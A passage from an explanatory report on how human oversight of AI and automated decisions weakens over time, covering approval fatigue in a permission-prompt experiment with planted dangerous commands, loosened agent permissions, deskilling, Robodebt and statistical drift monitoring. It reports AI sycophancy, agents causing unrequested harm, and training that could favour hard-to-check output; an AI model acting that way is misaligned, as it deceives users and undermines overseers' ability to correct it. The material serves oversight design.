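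Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers at work may well be more careful. Those who had already reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the human check with an automated one. But even reviewers who caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers would miss nearly half of them.

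Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight degrades the overseer and that this decline can reinforce itself. People who approve an agent's work instead of doing it get less practice at the judgment that reviewing requires. Developers may then treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. Tired users approve a confident summary more readily than a detailed one, so the training would favour agents whose work is harder to check. Nobody has yet observed this whole loop, although users' approval helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, as the previous section described.

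One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, and the user can't judge that request without following the agent's whole plan. This difference would make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which is too short to show what months of experience would do.

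### Losing the skill

Paying attention is of little use if reviewers can no longer do the task themselves. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

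Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
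|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it. Either they had become so much worse at searching that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the doctors were busier. Sánchez adds that the season could have played a part.

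Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of nearly 28 years. If AI did cause the drop, they had probably become less careful rather than less able, which would be easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

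The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill in either group, but its result for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had not improved these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. Among the less experienced doctors, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy.

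Some doctors doubt that losing a skill always matters. In a letter published under the Polish study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who let AI watch for polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider relying on the AI this way unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

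Chehade's example works because the new technology also took over handling emergencies. A reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors still needs the old skill, unless something else can catch those errors.

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed while landing in San Francisco because its pilots had set up the automatic throttle wrongly and thought it was controlling their speed. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues explain that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. The EU also requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The group, which includes flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors, along with unannounced breaks from AI.

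Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. A radiologist's unaided practice should therefore include diagnosing difficult cases as well as reading easy scans.

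### More cases, looser limits and new uses

A check can weaken even if every reviewer stays alert and skilled. If the benefits agency from the section on setting up a review step has five reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours a day, they have 4.5 minutes for each of 400 daily decisions. If the agency doubles the number of decisions and hires nobody, they have 2.25 minutes for a check that takes 4. The agency can still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, unless a workload cap forces it to admit the shortfall.

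Suppose the agency instead sends reviewers only the 100 decisions each day that the AI is least certain about. After the same doubling, they still see 100 a day, but these are now an eighth of all decisions instead of a quarter. Some cases that would have gone to a person last year now take effect without review, though nobody decided to loosen the threshold.

Users of coding agents themselves loosen the limits on what the agents can do without approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, including one that could delete files or send them elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,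 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's staff. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another agent with its safeguards off.

People who give an agent more freedom do not always stop overseeing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

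An organisation can also extend a tool to a use nobody approved, which is called scope creep. The COMPAS risk score is an example. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that developers had designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff decide on treatment and supervision, not to help judges with sentencing. A probation officer who relies on a wrong score can adjust the supervision a month later, but a judge usually sentences someone only once. A check that was adequate for the first use may therefore be too weak for the second.

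### When a breach becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how such changes come to seem acceptable. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was hot gas escaping through a booster rocket joint sealed by rubber rings. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but engineers had been finding it since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

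Each time NASA managers found damage after a flight, they investigated, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their decision through the proper channels. The next safe flight seemed to prove them right. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were doing anything wrong, so stricter enforcement of those procedures would not have stopped them.

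A run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but 24 safe flights are consistent with a risk of disaster as high as 12% per flight. A benefits officer who stops opening payslips can be misled in the same way. If the software is wrong in one case out of 200, there is about a 61% chance that the first 100 unchecked cases contain no error. If there is an error, the officer may never hear about it.

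### Robodebt: removing the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules rather than AI, removed the main human check. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

People on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks, and the tax office held a total for the whole year. When the two did not match, a compliance officer used to investigate, and could ask the person or the employer for payslips. The department handled about 20,000 such cases a year. Under Robodebt, which began with a pilot in 2015 and went online in 2016, an officer no longer had to investigate. The department sent up to 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for work they had done years earlier.

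If someone did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The system divides her $26,000 by 26, so she appears to have left $1,000 unreported in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, it calculates a debt of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

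Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work. An employee who checked the resulting notice usually had no payslips to compare it with.

The government had many warnings:

- In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required a person's actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left this out.
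- In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the department's leadership that the scheme was treating people unfairly.
- From March 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method.
- In 2018, an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, which officials never had it finalise.

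The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of this and had to repay it. Ministers had expected to save billions, but the Commission put the scheme's net cost at about $565 million. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

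Robodebt was unlawful from the start, so it had a launch defect in the first section's sense. The drift was in the department's older practice, because officials had used averaging as a last resort, when they could not get payslips, and Robodebt made it routine. The department treated each tribunal ruling as a separate case, so it could keep losing without asking whether the method was wrong.

### When less review is justified

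Keeping a poor human check can be more dangerous than replacing it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained serious harm that the user had not asked for. The second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual users in August 2026, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

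In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) decides how much autonomy software should have using much the same criteria given earlier for choosing a form of review, but also considers whether an attacker might interfere.

Ghanem also warns that an automated reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, particularly if both come from similar models. His measure divides the percentage of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses by the percentage of independently planted errors that it misses. If a reviewer misses 30% of the AI's own errors but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 3. An organisation that tested this reviewer only with planted errors would expect it to miss 10% of the AI's errors, when it actually misses 30%.

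Four conditions separate a justified reduction in review from drift. Robodebt failed all of them, while Anthropic's change met them in part:

| Condition | Robodebt | Anthropic's automated review |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion set in advance | Expected savings, with no standard for how many debts had to be correct | At least as safe as an average user's approvals, but no published pass mark |
| Evidence that the criterion is met | None that averaged debts were correct | Several tests, all run or paid for by Anthropic |
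| A named person who decides and knows the risks | Cabinet approved it without the legal advice | Administrators can decide for their organisation; otherwise Anthropic sets the default |
| A way back | Averaging continued despite the tribunal's rulings | Manual approval returns after repeated blocks, and users can switch back |

The evidence for reducing a human check must come from a source other than that check. The agreement test in Utah's staged pilot is weak in this respect. The benefits agency could instead have auditors work out the right answer from payslips in 300 randomly chosen cases, without seeing the AI's decision. If the AI were wrong at least 1% of the time, the auditors would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The agency could decide beforehand that the head of payments may end full review if the auditors find no errors, and must restore it if a later audit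 finds more than a set number of errors.

Restoring human review also takes people who can still do the work. If the agency moves its five reviewers to other jobs and nobody opens a payslip for two years, it may need months to rebuild the team, while wrong decisions continue. It would be safer to keep a few reviewers in practice on the random audits and to know in advance who would join them.

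## Detecting drift and acting on it

An organisation can restore a weakened check or withdraw a faulty model only if someone notices the problem. That person needs measurements from around launch for comparison, and a rule for how bad the results must get before anyone acts. Without the rule, people can easily explain away each bad month, as NASA's managers did with the damaged seals.

### From a constraint to an alarm

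Suppose a health insurer uses software to recommend which requests for treatment to refuse. Its constraint is that no refusal goes out unless a doctor has considered the patient's records. Nobody can monitor this as it stands, because an auditor can't count how often a doctor "considered" something. The insurer has to add three things before launch:

- A measure. A refusal counts as a violation if the log shows that no doctor opened the records, or if the doctor's written reasons mention nothing from them.
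- A baseline, which is the share of refusals that are violations when the process works normally. Here it is 1%.
- An alarm level, which is the number of violations at which a named person must investigate.

The insurer should correct every improper refusal it finds, even when the rate is no higher than the 1% baseline. The alarm is meant to show whether improper refusals have become more common.

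A small trial gives a poor baseline. If the insurer finds 3 violations in 300 refusals, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Finding 30 in 3,000 narrows the range to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The baseline should then stay fixed, because recalculating it every year from the previous 12 months would make slow drift part of the baseline.

Other constraints need other measures:

| Constraint | Measure | Alarm |
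|---|---|---|
| Software misses bleeds no more often in patients over 80 | Share of confirmed bleeds missed in each age group | The gap passes a set margin, or either group's rate passes its own limit |
| No payment stops because of another person's income | Share of audited cases where the identity numbers don't match | More mismatches than chance would explain |
| An AI agent never changes a prescription without approval | Changes in the log with no matching approval | One |

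In the last case, software can check every change, so sampling is unnecessary. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends splitting results by hospital and equipment generation as well as patient group.

Researchers have not settled which measures should trigger action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this among the questions future studies need to answer. For now, each organisation has to choose its own alarm levels and be able to defend them.

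### Rerunning a fixed set of test cases

A fixed set of test cases can reveal some problems before they affect anyone, whereas an audit of live decisions finds them only afterward. The insurer could collect 300 past requests, including rare and difficult ones, and have doctors agree on the right way to handle each. It would then run them through the system before launch and again after every change to the model, the prompt or the workflow, a practice software engineers call regression testing.

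*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen et al., 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends keeping every version of a prompt and retesting the prompt whenever the model changes. It also recommends running the tests continuously, because a cloud provider can update a model without the customer knowing. A customer that tested only after making its own changes could have missed the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not announce in advance.

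Language models complicate the comparison because the same prompt can produce different answers. The insurer should therefore run each case several times and compare rates. It should also compare the results case by case. If a new version fixes 10 cases and breaks 10 others, the total stays the same, but 10 kinds of patient may now get worse treatment. For an agent, the test has to cover the steps as well as the answer, since it could correctly refuse a request without passing it to a doctor.

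The EDPS warns that a change to the software can also make reviewers' training obsolete, so the insurer should retest its doctors with deliberately planted errors after each update.

Test cases can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy. Test cases also stay the same while real patients change, so a model can pass every test and still fail on current patients.

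### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the insurer sends out 3,000 refusals a month, and an auditor checks 300 of them, chosen at random. At the normal rate of 1%, the auditor should find about 3 violations, but the number will vary by chance. The insurer sets the alarm at 8:

| True violation rate | Expected violations in 300 | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1% |
| 2% | 6 | 25% |
| 3% | 9 | 68% |

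The alarm sounds falsely in about 1% of months, or once in seven years. It sounds in about two months out of three if the rate rises to 3%, but in only one month out of four if the rate rises to 2%. An alarm set at 6 would catch the rise to 2% in more than half of months, but would sound falsely about once a year.

These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the normal rate were really 1.5%, the alarm at 8 would also go off about once a year even if nothing had changed. Clusters of violations, such as several by one careless doctor on a busy day, would cause more false alarms.

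An auditor who notices only 80% of violations reduces the chance of catching a rise to 3% in a given month from 68% to about 43%. Auditors therefore need more time per case than the doctors they are checking, and should judge each case before they see the outcome. The insurer should also audit some approvals, because the EDPS recommends including different outcomes in the sample.

Complaints and appeals can reveal problems in cases that the audit didn't select. The insurer should track how many people appeal per 1,000 refusals and how many of them win. Both numbers are more useful as leads than as measures of the error rate. When a patient wins an appeal, someone should find out why the refusal was wrong and search for other refusals with the same cause. The department behind Robodebt never did this after its tribunal losses.

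### Adding up small increases with CUSUM

The monthly alarm ignores earlier months, so an insurer could find 6 violations every month for a year without setting it off. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds up these small excesses:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of violations this month, and *S*ₜ₋₁ is last month's score. The allowance, *k*, lies between the normal number of violations and the number that the insurer wants to detect. Each month, a count above *k* raises the score and a count below *k* lowers it. The score can't fall below zero, so a run of good months can't hide a later increase. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit, *h*.

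With *k* = 4 and *h* = 5, six months might look like this, with the true rate doubling to 2% after the third month:

| Month | Violations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 + 7 − 4 = 6 | 6 (alarm) |

No single month reached 8, so the monthly alarm would not have gone off. The score was last at zero in month 3, so the problem probably began soon after.

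On average, the two methods take this many months to sound:

| True violation rate | Monthly alarm at 8 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a false alarm) | 87 | 134 |
| 1.5% | 12 | 9 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With these settings, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and finds small increases sooner, while the monthly alarm finds a large jump slightly sooner. The insurer can run both on the same audit if it accepts a few more false alarms. Nine months is still a long time to miss a 50% increase in violations, and checking more cases is the main way to shorten it.

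### Where the numbers mislead

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals often need days or weeks to confirm who had sepsis, because staff have to code or review the records. For the Pennsylvania cancer model, the full outcomes took six months. In the meantime, hospitals can watch other signals, such as missing or delayed data, how often alerts fire and how quickly staff respond to them. In Pennsylvania, the rise in appointments without recent laboratory tests was visible long before the deaths were. These signals show that something has changed, but not whether the model is making more errors.

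Other outcomes are known only for some people. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, so its default figures don't measure wrongful rejections. To estimate these, it could have experts reassess a random sample of rejected applications, or lend to a small random group of applicants just below the cutoff. The meaning of a recorded outcome can also change. A hospital that counts transfers to intensive care as a sign of deterioration will record fewer when it has fewer beds, even if just as many patients deteriorate.

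Drift is harder to detect when it affects a small group. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the insurer's patients, so about 30 of the 300 audited refusals concern them. If their violation rate triples from 1% to 3%, the auditor will still usually find one violation or none. An alarm set at 3 violations would catch the change in only about 6% of months. If the auditor instead took half of the sample from this group, an alarm set at 5 would catch it in 47% of months and give a false alarm in about 2%. The insurer would then have to weight the two groups by their true shares of refusals to calculate its overall rate.

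To do this, the insurer has to know who belongs to the group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, also allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. Before using sensitive data, they must establish that other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

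Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If the insurer tracked 20 unrelated measures, each with a 1% monthly chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm in about one month in five. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the alarms. Raising each alarm level from 8 to 10 would reduce false alarms to about one month in 50, but would catch a rise to 3% in only 41% of months. It may be better to keep the lower level and respond to a first alarm by checking a second sample.

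Override rates are especially easy to misread. Take the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, with reviewers who catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its right answers:

| | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| The AI improves and is wrong in 5% of cases | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Reviewers get careless and catch only 30% of errors | 4.8% | 8.8% |

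The override rate falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but errors fall in one and rise by half in the other. Seeding errors makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. Many studies do not report the override rate. Four of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* did, with rates from 12% to 38%.

### Who has to monitor

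The EU puts the main duty on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the AI Act's text as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must have a monitoring plan. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act. Much of this data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

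Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring rules in Article 72 as in force since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The template was going to be binding, but the amended law makes it voluntary. Providers can therefore adapt their plans to their products, but regulators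 will find those plans harder to compare.

In the United States, the FDA focuses more on changes that the manufacturer plans. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell an AI device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes the FDA as increasingly emphasising monitoring after deployment. A change control plan can't prevent drift in a model that nobody has changed. It also allows a device to change several times under one authorisation, so a hospital's contract should require notice of each update.

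Another US rule, HTI-5, reduces the information that hospitals receive about predictive tools. It appeared on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how developers built a tool or how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals can still request this information when they buy a tool. A hospital that doesn't get it will have to measure its own baseline, and won't know whether the tool performed worse there from the start than it did where the vendor tested it.

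### How little monitoring researchers report

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The article does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the studies were chosen. Its conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" at launch also goes too far, because researchers often write about a project when it starts and may leave out monitoring that the hospital set up later.

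Many tools also lack the evidence a hospital needs to set a baseline. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Manufacturers may have tested others without registering or publishing the work, but hospitals can't use unpublished results to set a baseline.

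Even the guidance for developers includes little about clinicians' role. Evans (2026) cites an earlier review of reporting guidelines and frameworks for medical AI, which found that very few covered the involvement of the people affected. All of this evidence comes from written documents, so it can't show what share of hospitals monitor their AI. But a hospital that starts monitoring now will find few published examples to copy.

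### Stopping the system and falling back

Eight violations could be due to chance, so the insurer might respond to an alarm by checking another 300 refusals within a few days. If the possible harm is severe or permanent, it should stop the system without waiting for those results. But stopping can also do harm. A hospital that turns off a good cancer-detection tool because of a false alarm may miss cancers. The organisation should therefore decide before launch which alarms should lead to a second sample and which to an immediate stop.

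Often it's enough to restrict the system. The insurer's software could keep approving requests, while doctors decide every request it doesn't approve from the patient's records, without seeing its recommendation. A hospital could stop using a tool for one group of patients or on one type of scanner.

If a recent update caused the problem, the organisation can restore the previous version. To do this, it needs a saved copy of the old model or continued access to it, along with the old prompt, thresholds and data connections, because an old model may fail with a new prompt. Badagi and colleagues point out that cloud providers retire models on their own timetable, so the old version may no longer exist. Restoring it also won't help if the problem comes from a change in the patient population, since the old version would face the same new population.

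The remaining option is manual work, which takes more people than many organisations have. If the benefits agency from earlier sections needs 15 minutes to decide a case without AI, its 400 daily decisions would take 100 hours. That would require 17 people working six hours each, but the agency has five reviewers. If only 40 of those decisions would stop someone's payments, the agency could let payments continue by default and have two people decide those 40. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, and the agency would have to accept this cost in advance. A fallback is safe only if waiting does less harm than a wrong decision, so a hospital couldn't leave its scans unread.

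Someone must have the power to stop the system at any hour. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool, supported by an oversight group with clinical, technical, safety and legal expertise. The hospital should also keep its own record of which version is running, even if the vendor supplies the updates. The owner needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and both need to be able to turn the tool off without calling the vendor. They should practise doing this, because that is the only way to be sure they can.

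Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A single reviewer should be able to stop it, but the owner and the oversight group should both approve a restart. Neither decision should rest with a manager whose targets depend on the system's savings.

### Finding the cause and correcting past decisions

Before changing anything else, the organisation should save the logs, prompts and versions in use when the alarm sounded. It can then narrow down the cause by comparing the fixed test cases with the live audit:

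| Fixed test cases | Live audit | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, the prompt or an update by the provider |
| Same | Worse | New kinds of cases, changes in the data, or the reviewers |
| Worse | Same | A software fault that reviewers are catching or that real cases rarely trigger |

If the test cases give the same results as before, seeded errors can help show whether the reviewers have changed. If the system looks up documents before it answers, staff should test the search separately from the answer, because the model may have reasoned correctly from an outdated policy that the search returned. The EDPS recommends a formal root-cause analysis after each failure and warns against scapegoating. An insurer that disciplined one doctor for skipping records might never notice that it had given every doctor too little time to read them.

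The next step is to reopen past decisions. In the CUSUM example, the auditor found 18 violations among the 900 refusals checked in months 4 to 6. The insurer sent out 9,000 refusals in that time, so there were probably about 180 violations. Correcting only the 18 would do nothing for the other 160 or so patients, who haven't been identified. If the cause was a form that hid the patient's records, the insurer can search for every refusal that used it. If it can't find the cause, it may have to review all 9,000. It should also check some refusals from before month 4, because the estimated starting date could be wrong.

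This work depends on old records, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. CUSUM would take about nine months to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, so an insurer that kept logs for only six months would have lost those from the first few months. Logs should be kept for longer than it takes to learn outcomes, detect drift and investigate it. Privacy law may limit how long an insurer can keep them, so the insurer has to justify the extra months.

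People harmed by a wrong decision should hear about it without having to appeal. A letter should explain in plain language what went wrong, what the organisation has corrected and how to claim for any remaining loss. A patient who went without treatment may need an urgent appointment, so the insurer should contact the most seriously affected people first. Article 20 requires providers to inform companies and authorities, but doesn't mention the people affected. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI that includes incident investigation, communication with patients and redress, but acknowledges that the law doesn't yet impose every duty in it.

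Before restarting the repaired system, the organisation has to test it on the original cases, on new ones that reproduce the fault and on recent live cases. It can run the system in the background while people make the real decisions, then compare the system's decisions with theirs. To test the whole process, including the doctors' review, the insurer could restart with an auditor checking each refusal before it goes out.

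The insurer should choose the pass mark beforehand. To be confident that the violation rate is below 2%, it could check 1,000 refusals and allow no more than 12 violations. A process that was back at 1% would pass about 80% of the time. With only 300 refusals, the same test would allow just one violation, and a process at 1% would fail about 80% of the time. After a pass, the insurer can reset the CUSUM score to zero, but it should keep the original 1% baseline and audit more often for the first few months.
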